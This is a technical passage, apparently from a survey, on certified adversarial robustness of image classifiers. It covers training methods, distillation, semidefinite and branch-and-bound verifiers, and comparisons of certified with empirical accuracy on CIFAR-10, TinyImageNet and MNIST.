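CTBench mainly tuned for certified accuracy, which can favour networks that do badly on unaltered images. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared whole Pareto fronts, the curves that show the trade-off between certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. A network is on the front if no other network found in the search is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. They studied box training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 networks during the search and evaluated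 them with bounds that are quick to compute. They then checked a selection of the best with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under the fast bounds and under α,β-CROWN was only 0.33 across ten networks. The search may therefore have discarded some networks that branch and bound would have certified well.

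Even so, the study shows that researchers had undertuned the older methods. CROWN-IBP gained the most. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its CTBench network had 67.60% accuracy on unaltered images and 57.11% certified accuracy, while the new search found a network with 76.33% and 60.94%. Early versions of box training and CROWN-IBP moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound loss, but later papers dropped this transition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the transition was crucial and that the ordinary loss should often keep much of the weight.

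The search also supports the earlier evidence that tight bounds help training at small radii and harm it at large ones. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, the settings it selected at 2/255 kept most or all of the weight on the CROWN bound until the end of training, while those at 8/255 shifted almost all the weight to the box bound.

No method was best everywhere. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SABR had the highest accuracy on unaltered images and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combined front included networks from all four methods, and the two older methods did better where accuracy on unaltered images was high.

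### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs or internal activations. Both use adversarially trained teachers, to pass on some of their higher accuracy to the student.

CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a distillation penalty to the CC-IBP loss. The penalty compares the features of the two networks, meaning the activations that enter the last layer. For each feature, CC-Dist computes an interval for the student with the ends

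(1 − α) · (value under attack) + α · (box lower bound),
(1 − α) · (value under attack) + α · (box upper bound).

It then adds the squared distance between the teacher's value on the unaltered image and the farther end of this interval. The penalty falls as the student's features approach the teacher's and as the interval narrows.

In six training runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59% and average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs. Teachers with ordinary training gave worse results than adversarially trained ones.

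Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x₀ ‖ student at x′) + α · L_box,

where x′ is the input found by attacking the student. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when both networks give the same probabilities.

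With an ordinary label, the attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favours a larger margin. A teacher's probabilities instead set a finite best margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and a rival 0.1, the student's best margin over that rival is ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gives a smoother objective.

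The distillation term is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the definition of an expressive loss. It still performs at least as well as MTL-IBP in the AD-CERT paper's experiments, which suggests that a mixture of attacks and bounds can be useful without meeting that definition exactly.

Melis and colleagues ran two distillation methods, AD-CERT and CC-Dist, with the same teacher and settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist reached 59.80%. However, the settings were those chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist had reached about 64.5% in its own paper. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the change in setup, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist could reduce it.

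### Certified accuracies in 2026

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. For each method in Kaulen and colleagues, it shows whichever of their listed networks has the highest certified accuracy. All the networks except SortNet use ReLUs and nearly the same seven-layer design.

| Method | Source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
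|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box training | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| Box training | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 / 60.94 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
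| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | *Learning Better Certified Models* | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
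| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, 65.08%, but it leads MTL-IBP by only about half a point. Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences of that size because retraining a network from a different random start can change its results by as much. CC-Dist may be the better choice for many purposes, since its certified accuracy is 0.65 points lower but its accuracy on unaltered images is 2.4 points higher.

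On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, 30.67%. Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT as the state of the art, but they compared it with the CTBench figures, where MTL-IBP scores about three points lower. Nobody has yet tuned AD-CERT in the same way, so it is unclear which method is better.

Results have also improved on the reduced ImageNet photographs at ε = 1/255. CC-Dist reaches 14.12% certified accuracy and classifies 28.62% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 6% and 16% for the early box-trained network of Gowal and colleagues.

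At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely risen. Box training with improved initialisation and regularisation reached 34.97% in 2021, and five years later the best ReLU network in the table reaches 35.84%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, although accuracy on unaltered images has risen by several points.

SortNet, from 2022, does much better at this radius, with 40.39%. Its design ensures that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. A margin can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, and any image with a larger margin is certified without a relaxation. SortNet does worse than the mixed methods on the other two benchmarks.

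*Learning Better Certified Models* suggests, based on SortNet's lead, that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255. The approximation theorems for box bounds imply that some ReLU network could match SortNet's certificates, so any such limit must apply only to networks of practical size or come from the training methods.

### Tuning on the test set

These figures probably overstate how well the methods would do on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the training settings by their results on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it in their main study so that others could compare the results. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out as a validation set, the trade-off curves were worse for all four methods at 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. Having fewer images to train on may explain part of the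 drop.

The search also adds to the bias by training each candidate only once, since a network could reach the curve through a favourable random start. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three random seeds, some no longer belonged on the curve.

Despite both problems, the verifier's proofs hold for the individual test images. But the share of test images it certifies is a biased estimate of the share it would certify among new images.

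### Which verifier, and for how long

Networks trained purely on box bounds can be verified with little more than those bounds, but verifying networks from mixed training at a small radius depends on branch and bound. For the original MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of the test images and branch and bound certified 63.24%. At 8/255, where training puts far more weight on the box bounds, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%. SABR shows the same pattern. SortNet can be certified from its output margins alone.

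Because most images are easy, Melis and colleagues first try methods that need little compute. They discard misclassified images and those on which AutoAttack succeeds. They then try box bounds, CROWN, and CROWN with optimised slopes, and run branch and bound only on the images that remain. Certifying their CIFAR-10 network took about 73 hours at 2/255 and 10 hours at 8/255, on part of one GPU.

Verification can take longer than training. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 237 hours on the search, in which they trained 300 networks, and 1,311 hours on the final verification of ten of them. The final verification for SABR took 1,585 hours. When they reduced the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, these verification times fell to 208 and 227 hours. They describe this as a reduction of more than ten times, but their figures give a factor of six to seven.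 Nearly the same settings came out best with the shorter limit, though certified accuracies were slightly lower. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should now aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

Even branch and bound usually fails to certify adversarially trained networks. Mao and colleagues tried it on ten images per network, with 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none. *Learning Better Certified Models* tests the teachers on 500 images per dataset, with up to 600 seconds per image. Branch and bound certified 1.2% of the images for the 2/255 CIFAR-10 teacher and none for the 8/255 teacher. But it certified 17.4% for the TinyImageNet teacher, compared with 32.6% for the student on the same images.

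## Stronger verifiers on networks not trained for verification

Bounds can be useful even on networks that were not trained on them, although the failures of branch and bound on some adversarially trained networks seem to suggest otherwise. Verifiers have certified other adversarially trained networks, mostly smaller ones, since 2018. Some of the first successes came from semidefinite relaxations, which track products of activations as well as the activations themselves.

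### A ReLU written with products

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from three conditions that describe a ReLU exactly. If x is its input and z its output, then

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ x,  z(z − x) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or x, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. A product can also express the limits on an input. If x lies between l and u, then (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which means x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

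Let v be a vector containing the number 1, all the inputs and all the activations, and let P = vvᵀ be the matrix of all products of two entries of v. Because v contains a 1, P also contains the activations themselves. Every condition is linear in the entries of P. The ReLU equation, for instance, sets the entry for z² equal to the entry for xz. The only nonconvex requirement left is that P equal vvᵀ for some vector v, which means that P has rank one. Raghunathan and colleagues replace this requirement with the weaker one that P be positive semidefinite. The result is a convex problem whose optimum bounds the margin.

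Any positive semidefinite matrix whose top-left entry is 1 contains the averages of some random vector's entries and of their pairwise products. So the relaxation in effect lets the activations be random and requires the ReLU equation to hold only on average.

A small network shows what this gains. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let the margin be 2.5 − p − q, where

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  q = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

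The largest possible value of p + q is 2, so the true minimum margin is 0.5. Each ReLU's input ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangle relaxation gives p ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and q ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. These bounds add up to x₁ + 2, which can be as large as 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5.

For the semidefinite bound, write s for a ReLU's input. The equation z² = sz is the same as (2z − s)² = s². If this holds on average, the average of 2z − s is at most the square root of the average of s². Applying this to both neurons gives

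average of p + q ≤ average of x₁ + (√A + √B)/2,

where A and B are the averages of (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². The two squares always add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4, so √A + √B is at most 2√2. Hence p + q is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the margin is at least 0.09. The semidefinite relaxation certifies the network and the triangle relaxation does not. The triangles ignore the fact that the two ReLU inputs cannot both have size 2 at once, whereas the matrix of products retains it.

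For a single ReLU, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. With l = −1 and u = 4, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.8 when the input is 0, while the semidefinite relaxation allows up to 1. The semidefinite relaxation also gives no improvement for the earlier pair of cancelling ReLUs, where both relaxations give a bound of 1 − k/2. Its advantage appears when many neurons combine the same inputs in different ways. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for one hidden layer with d inputs, m ReLUs and random weights of 1 or −1. The linear program's upper bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound grows with the square root of the width.

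### Three certificates on three networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three networks that they call foreign because their training did not involve the verifier being tested. Two have one hidden layer of 500 units. One of these was trained to minimise the group's earlier semidefinite bound, which works only for a single hidden layer, and the other to minimise Wong and Kolter's linear bound. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained only against PGD attacks. The table gives error rates on 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1.

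| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Certified error, new semidefinite relaxation | Certified error, linear program | Certified error, earlier semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier semidefinite bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Linear bound | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

Each older certificate failed on the network trained for the other, as happened when the verifiers were swapped earlier. The new relaxation worked on all three networks. It also beat each older certificate on the network trained for that certificate, so a network is not always easiest to certify with the bound it was trained on.

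Each of the older certificates depends on a property that training on that certificate produces. The linear program is tight when few ReLUs are unstable, meaning that the allowed perturbations can switch them on or off. For a typical image, 20% of the hidden units are unstable in the network trained on the linear bound, compared with 75% in the network trained on the earlier semidefinite bound. That semidefinite bound limits the network's gradient over the whole input space, so it is loose for a network whose gradient is small only near real images.

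Some of the remaining gap on the PGD-trained networks may reflect real weakness in the networks. After the PGD attack, the average margin was 1.2 on the images that the new relaxation failed to certify, compared with 4.5 on the certified images, so a stronger attack might succeed on some of the uncertified ones. The relaxation also depends on interval bounds for the hidden layers, which take less computation. Without them, its certified error rose above 90%.

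At about the same time, Tjeng and Tedrake's mixed-integer solver also had early success, reaching a certified error of 7.2% on a PGD-trained convolutional network for MNIST at ε = 0.1. But Xiao and colleagues found that exact solvers were unreliable on such networks. The semidefinite program was slow even on small dense networks, taking about 25 minutes per image, compared with five minutes for the linear program.

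### From hundreds of activations to thousands

Standard semidefinite solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of activations, or about ten petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to linear growth.

The solver works with the dual problem, so it can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. The semidefinite condition becomes a penalty that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix. The solver approximates this eigenvalue without storing the matrix, by multiplying the matrix by a series of vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. An exact eigenvalue calculation then makes the final bound rigorous. On a large convolutional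 network, this takes five minutes, compared with 0.2 seconds for an approximate calculation.

The table shows results for networks trained only on ordinary images, PGD attacks or both, in per cent of 500 test images.

| Network | Data and ε | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, semidefinite | Certified, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, layers of 200, 100 and 50 | MNIST, 0.1 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
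| Dense, two layers of 100 | MNIST, 0.1 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 |
| Convolutional, 10,000 activations | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| Convolutional, 10,000 activations | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| Convolutional, 20,000 activations | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

The top row shows the PGD-trained network from 2018. Its certified accuracy rose from 82% to 91.0%, mainly because Dathathri and colleagues computed the hidden-layer bounds with CROWN instead of interval arithmetic.

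The next row is one of the networks on which Salman and colleagues had demonstrated the convex relaxation barrier. The semidefinite relaxation certified 79.2% of its 500 images in at most about 15 minutes each, compared with the 65.63% of the full test set that a mixed-integer solver had certified with an hour per image. (Dathathri and colleagues print 34.4% for the mixed-integer solver, which appears to be its error rate and not its accuracy.)

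Larger networks are harder to certify. On CIFAR-10, the gap between accuracy under PGD attack and certified accuracy is 13 percentage points for the smaller convolutional network and 31 for the larger. Dathathri and colleagues saw it widen further in preliminary tests on bigger networks. Certifying a single image could take up to three hours on a graphics processor. Results also varied considerably between networks of the same size. For two more CIFAR-10 networks with these architectures, also not trained for verification, the linear program certified 26.8% of images on one and 20.4% on the other, while the semidefinite relaxation certified 47.8% and 46.0%, respectively.

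Certificates for networks not trained for verification are useful even if certified training works well. Changing how a production model is trained may be impractical, and sometimes a network is part of the property to be verified. For example, if a generative model is used to describe realistic changes in lighting, the verifier has to bound that model too. Dathathri and colleagues tested the image-producing half of such a model, with about 10,000 activations, on MNIST. They certified it against input changes about 50 times as large as interval bounds could handle.

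### Low-rank matrices

Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, write the semidefinite relaxation's matrix variable P as UUᵀ, where U has only r columns. Setting r = 1 gives the exact verification problem, and setting r to the number of rows in P gives the full semidefinite relaxation. For an MNIST network with 200 ReLUs, P has almost a million entries, while U has about ten thousand at r = 10.

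The smaller problem is not convex, so an optimiser might stop at a point that is not the minimum. Chiu and Zhang avoid false certificates by using the optimiser's dual multipliers, which give a valid lower bound even if it has not found the minimum. If this bound is poor, an eigenvector of the dual matrix gives a direction for continuing the search with one more column. Ten columns were enough in their experiments, although the theoretical guarantee can require a number that grows with the square root of the number of neurons. The dual problem is the same for every number of columns r, so the certified bound can approach that of the full semidefinite relaxation but never exceed it.

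The tests used three MNIST networks from Salman and colleagues, each with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one was trained on Wong and Kolter's bound. The last two were trained for ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, but the tests used ℓ2 changes. An ℓ2 ball of radius ρ contains every image whose squared pixel changes add up to at most ρ². At ρ = 1.0, one pixel could go from black to white, or all 784 could change by about 0.036.

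The table counts images among the first 1,000 that each network classified correctly, with the average time per image in brackets. The low-rank method takes its bounds on the hidden neurons from the best linear program.

| Training | ℓ2 radius | Resisted PGD | Low-rank method | α,β-CROWN | Best linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
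| Adversarial | 1.3 | 614 | 569 (38 s) | 399 (94 s) | 25 (10 s) |
| Adversarial | 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| On the linear bound | 1.0 | 755 | 730 (218 s) | 641 (10 s) | 411 (16 s) |
| On the linear bound | 1.3 | 612 | 514 (129 s) | 430 (33 s) | 61 (19 s) |
| On the linear bound | 1.5 | 505 | 391 (98 s) | 316 (64 s) | 23 (20 s) |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 916 | 911 (128 s) | 797 (23 s) | 728 (8 s) |
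| Ordinary | 0.5 | 732 | 696 (127 s) | 424 (159 s) | 232 (16 s) |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 485 | 381 (156 s) | 124 (253 s) | 37 (19 s) |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 1.0, only 12 of the 1,000 images remain undecided, so PGD had measured its robustness almost exactly. The linear program had failed to certify 565 of the 774 images that resisted PGD, nearly all because its relaxation was loose. At radius 1.5, 60 images are undecided.

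Training on the linear bound helped the linear program at radius 1.0 but barely at 1.5. It did not help the low-rank method, which certified fewer images for the network trained this way than for the adversarially trained one at every radius. So the benefit of training on a bound can be specific to the kind of input change as well as to the verifier.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less certain. The verifier had a limit of 300 seconds per image and ran on an Apple laptop, without the Nvidia graphics processors it is designed for, so it could probably have certified more images on other hardware. The ℓ2 ball also puts it at a disadvantage.

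### Why the ℓ2 ball is hard for linear bounds

In an ℓ2 ball, if one coordinate moves by the full radius, the others cannot move at all, whereas a box lets every coordinate reach its limit at once. Relaxations that treat neurons separately lose this connection between coordinates. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restores part of it with little extra computation.

Suppose 100 ReLUs each receive one coordinate of an input that lies within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from zero. The sum of their outputs is at most 10, which it reaches when every coordinate is 0.1. Treated separately, each coordinate ranges over [−1, 1], so each output is at most (xᵢ + 1)/2. Adding these limits gives

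sum of outputs ≤ (sum of the xᵢ)/2 + 50.

The sum of the xᵢ is at most 10, so the bound is 55. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of 1/2 but uses a semidefinite argument to find a smaller constant valid for the whole ball. The constant falls from 50 to 5 in this example, and the bound becomes 5 + 5 = 10, which is exact. In general, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to the square root of the number of neurons. The method adds only one adjustable parameter per layer, so it fits into ordinary bound propagation.

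Chiu and colleagues tested their semidefinite-based verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights, far too large for a conventional semidefinite solver. It certified 63.5% of the images against ℓ2 changes, taking 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN, β-CROWN and a newer branch-and-bound method, BICCOS, certified between 2.5% and 6%. But a much simpler method, which multiplies limits on how much each layer can amplify a change, already certified 47.5%. That product is useless for most networks, so this one must amplify changes unusually little. The result shows that semidefinite reasoning can scale, but it is weak evidence about adversarially trained networks in general.

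*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, October 2026) tracks only some of the products, chosen separately for each image and rival class. It favours unstable neurons that have wide intervals and a strong influence on the margin. For each chosen pair of activations a and b, it requires the square of the matrix entry for ab to be at most the product of the entries for a² and b², which is the semidefinite condition restricted to a two-by-two piece of the matrix. With the same bounds on the neurons, the result lies between those of the linear and the semidefinite program. Maleki and colleagues report certified accuracy competitive with α,β-CROWN on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also save time by using the slower relaxations only for rival classes that faster ones cannot rule out. On a dense MNIST network, this matched the semidefinite program's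 certified accuracy in up to 86.3% less time.

### Branch and bound with cutting planes

Most of the progress in practical verifiers has instead come from methods like those in α,β-CROWN, which computes its linear bounds for many branches at once on a graphics processor and, in newer versions, adds cutting planes. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every real activation pattern satisfies but some relaxed ones do not. The earlier inequality that limits the ReLU's output in x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to 1 − x₂ is an example.

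Branch and bound can also produce cuts as it runs, which is the idea behind BICCOS. Let a₁ and a₂ be the switches of two neurons, equal to 1 when the neuron is on. If the verifier has already proved that no counterexample exists with both neurons on, it can add

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1

to the remaining branches. The relaxation would otherwise allow both switches to be 0.7. The proof from one branch thereby tightens the bounds in the others. The inequality does not hold for every input, but it holds for any counterexample still to be found, and that is enough. According to the tool's description in Ladner and colleagues, it also has branching rules for functions other than ReLUs, which transformers need, and it still uses a mixed-integer solver for small networks.

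VNN-COMP, a contest for such tools, grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) to thirteen tools in 2026. The leading tools all combine bound propagation with branch and bound, and no entrant's description mentions a semidefinite relaxation.

Many of the image classifiers in the 2026 contest had certified training, including those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The table shows four sets of questions about networks with little or no certified training. The last column gives results for SuperSimple, the baseline that never branches.

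| Set | Networks | Questions | Disproved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 ReLUs each | 186 | 47 | 139 | 54 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers, 128 ReLUs each | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 161 |
| YOLO | A small object detector | 72 | 0 | 66 | 8 |
| ViT | Two small vision transformers | 200 | 0 | 123 | none listed |

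Exact verification has become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of just under two minutes per query. On the safeNLP networks, which were trained with PGD, α,β-CROWN solved every query within 20 seconds. On both sets, bounds without branching were enough for almost two-fifths of the provable queries, so plain linear relaxations are not vacuous on these small networks.

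The other two sets are less clear examples of networks not trained for verification. The object detector's training combined PGD with a penalty on absolute weights, which makes a network easier to verify. One of the two transformers was trained only with PGD, while the other's loss also included a box loss with a weight of 0.01. Each transformer has about 70,000 weights and classifies roughly 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The set has 100 questions for each transformer, all at a radius of 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 in total, so at least 23 of its proofs concern the transformer trained only with PGD. The organisers had already removed the images that a CROWN-like method could easily certify, which left the harder ones.

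A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but this result needs independent confirmation. The set contains almost no questions with known counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also found proofs for only 35 of the 200 questions about CIFAR-100 networks, where α,β-CROWN found 127.

The largest network in the contest was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in all 18 questions about this network. Some of the questions allow only one pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 colour values to change, but the contest report does not give the radii. Changing one pixel affects few neurons at first, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard such a question is.

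### How much of "only" survives

Semidefinite relaxations, mixed-integer solvers and branch and bound have all certified large shares of images for networks trained only against attacks. The claim that bounds are meaningful only after training on them is therefore not true in general. Wong and Kolter's more cautious claim, that their bounds are most useful on networks trained to minimise them, fits these results better.

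The claim is more accurate as a rule of thumb about linear relaxations without branching, but it must then specify a radius. For the ordinarily trained network in Chiu and Zhang's tests, the best linear program certified 728 of the 916 images that resisted PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, but only 37 of 485 at 0.7. The larger radius made more neurons unstable and widened their intervals, so triangle relaxations applied to each neuron separately could prove almost nothing.

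As a statement about scale, the claim is still close to the truth for today's tools. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a semidefinite relaxation certified 39.6% of images for an attack-trained network with 10,000 activations in 2020, while branch and bound certified 1.2% for an adversarially trained teacher network in 2026. The comparison is not fair, because the semidefinite relaxation had a limit of three hours per image and branch and bound had ten minutes. The teacher's true robust accuracy is also unknown, so it is unclear how many more images a perfect verifier could certify.

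Scale here means the number of neurons that the allowed changes can switch on or off, so it depends on the radius as much as on the architecture. The TinyImageNet teacher processes larger images than the CIFAR-10 teachers, but its radius was only 1/255, and branch and bound certified a much larger share of its images.

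## What certifiable models cost and what their guarantees cover

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is about twice the best certified accuracy of a ReLU network. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. In April 2026, its top network had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same network first in June. The best certified accuracy at this radius is 40.39%, from SortNet, and the best for a ReLU network is 35.84%, from AD-CERT. Both are below the 44.04% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network under AutoAttack.

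### Where the difference comes from

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images in each of four groups for three networks. The middle row shows the adversarially trained teacher from which the AD-CERT network learned. Melis and colleagues used the same seven-layer design for these two networks.

| Network | Wrong without any change | Correct, but an attack succeeds | Survives attacks, unproved | Proved robust |
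|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench's best | 6.32 | 19.97 | 73.71 | not reported |
| Teacher | 26.45 | 31.56 | 41.99 | none of ten tried |
| AD-CERT | 46.31 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 35.84 |

The leaderboard's best network has 73.71% accuracy under attack, 37.87 points above the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy of 35.84%. The AD-CERT network's accuracy on unaltered images is 39.99 points lower, which is more than the whole gap. Attacks narrow the gap by 2.97 points because they lower the AD-CERT network's accuracy by less, although they overturn a larger share of its correct predictions (32%, compared with 21% for the other network). The remaining 0.85 points come from images on which neither the attack nor the verifier succeeded.

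Accuracy on unaltered images is exact, but robust accuracy is known only within bounds. The AD-CERT network's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so at most 0.85 percentage points of it are unproved. For the teacher, the attacks establish only an upper bound of 41.99%, so exactly how much certified training reduced true robust accuracy is unknown.

Some evidence suggests that the attack figures are close to the networks' true robust accuracy. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, and for 93 of its 98 defended networks this is within 0.13 points of the AutoAttack figure. The five exceptions combine several networks or add unusual components. For example, MeanSparse's accuracy fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when an attack took its extra component into account, and the accuracy of a network built around a differential equation fell from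 71.28% to 64.20%. On small MNIST networks, Chiu and Zhang's verifier also confirmed most of the robustness that PGD had suggested. But neither finding rules out rare damaging inputs in a large network.

Comparing networks of the same design separates the effect of certified training from that of scale. Of the 37.87 points, 31.72 lie between the leaderboard's best network and the teacher. Both were trained against attacks, but the leaderboard's network is much larger and its training used 300 million synthetic images. Another 5.30 points lie between the teacher and the AD-CERT network under attack, and the remaining 0.85 lie between the AD-CERT network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy. The need for certificates may still explain part of the 31.72 points, because box bounds loosen with depth and width, which discourages using larger networks.

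Melis and colleagues report the same comparison on other benchmarks. The table gives the teacher's figure first and the certified student's second, in per cent.

| Data and ε | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Student's certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 99.25 | 98.97 / 98.55 | 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 98.85 | 93.83 / 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 79.21 | 72.41 / 68.39 | 65.08 |
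| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 53.69 | 41.99 / 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 40.06 | 33.16 / 31.14 | 28.19 |

On MNIST at 0.3, the student is provably more robust than its teacher on these test images, because at least 93.98% of them are safe for the student and at most 93.83% are safe for the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a better verifier could raise certified accuracy by up to 3.31 points, the share still unproved. That is nearly as much as the 4.02 points lost under attack. At 8/255, a better verifier could add less than one point.

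Certifiable models lose more ordinary accuracy on harder data. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports ordinary accuracy of 40.30% for an empirically robust teacher and 28.17% for its certified student. Under attack, their accuracy is 25.34% and 17.87%.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the defended networks on RobustBench with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust networks were on average 5.85 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended network, which reaches 99.50%. The AD-CERT network is almost 46 points less accurate than that undefended network.

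### Using bounds to resist attacks

Researchers commonly assume that certified training increases provable robustness at the expense of robustness to attacks. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) tested whether certified training losses could improve robustness to attacks if tuned for that purpose.

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of adversarial training with one-step attacks. This training takes little compute, but the network can suddenly learn to resist only the one-step attack, and its accuracy under PGD then drops to almost zero. Earlier work linked this failure to a loss that is far from linear around each image. Small box bounds tend to accompany a more nearly linear loss, so penalising large bounds might prevent catastrophic overfitting.

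De Palma and colleagues tried MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a cheaper penalty of their own, ForwAbs. ForwAbs starts with the width 2ε for each input and multiplies it by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, ignoring the ReLUs:

width₁ = 2ε|W₁|1,  widthₖ = |Wₖ| widthₖ₋₁,

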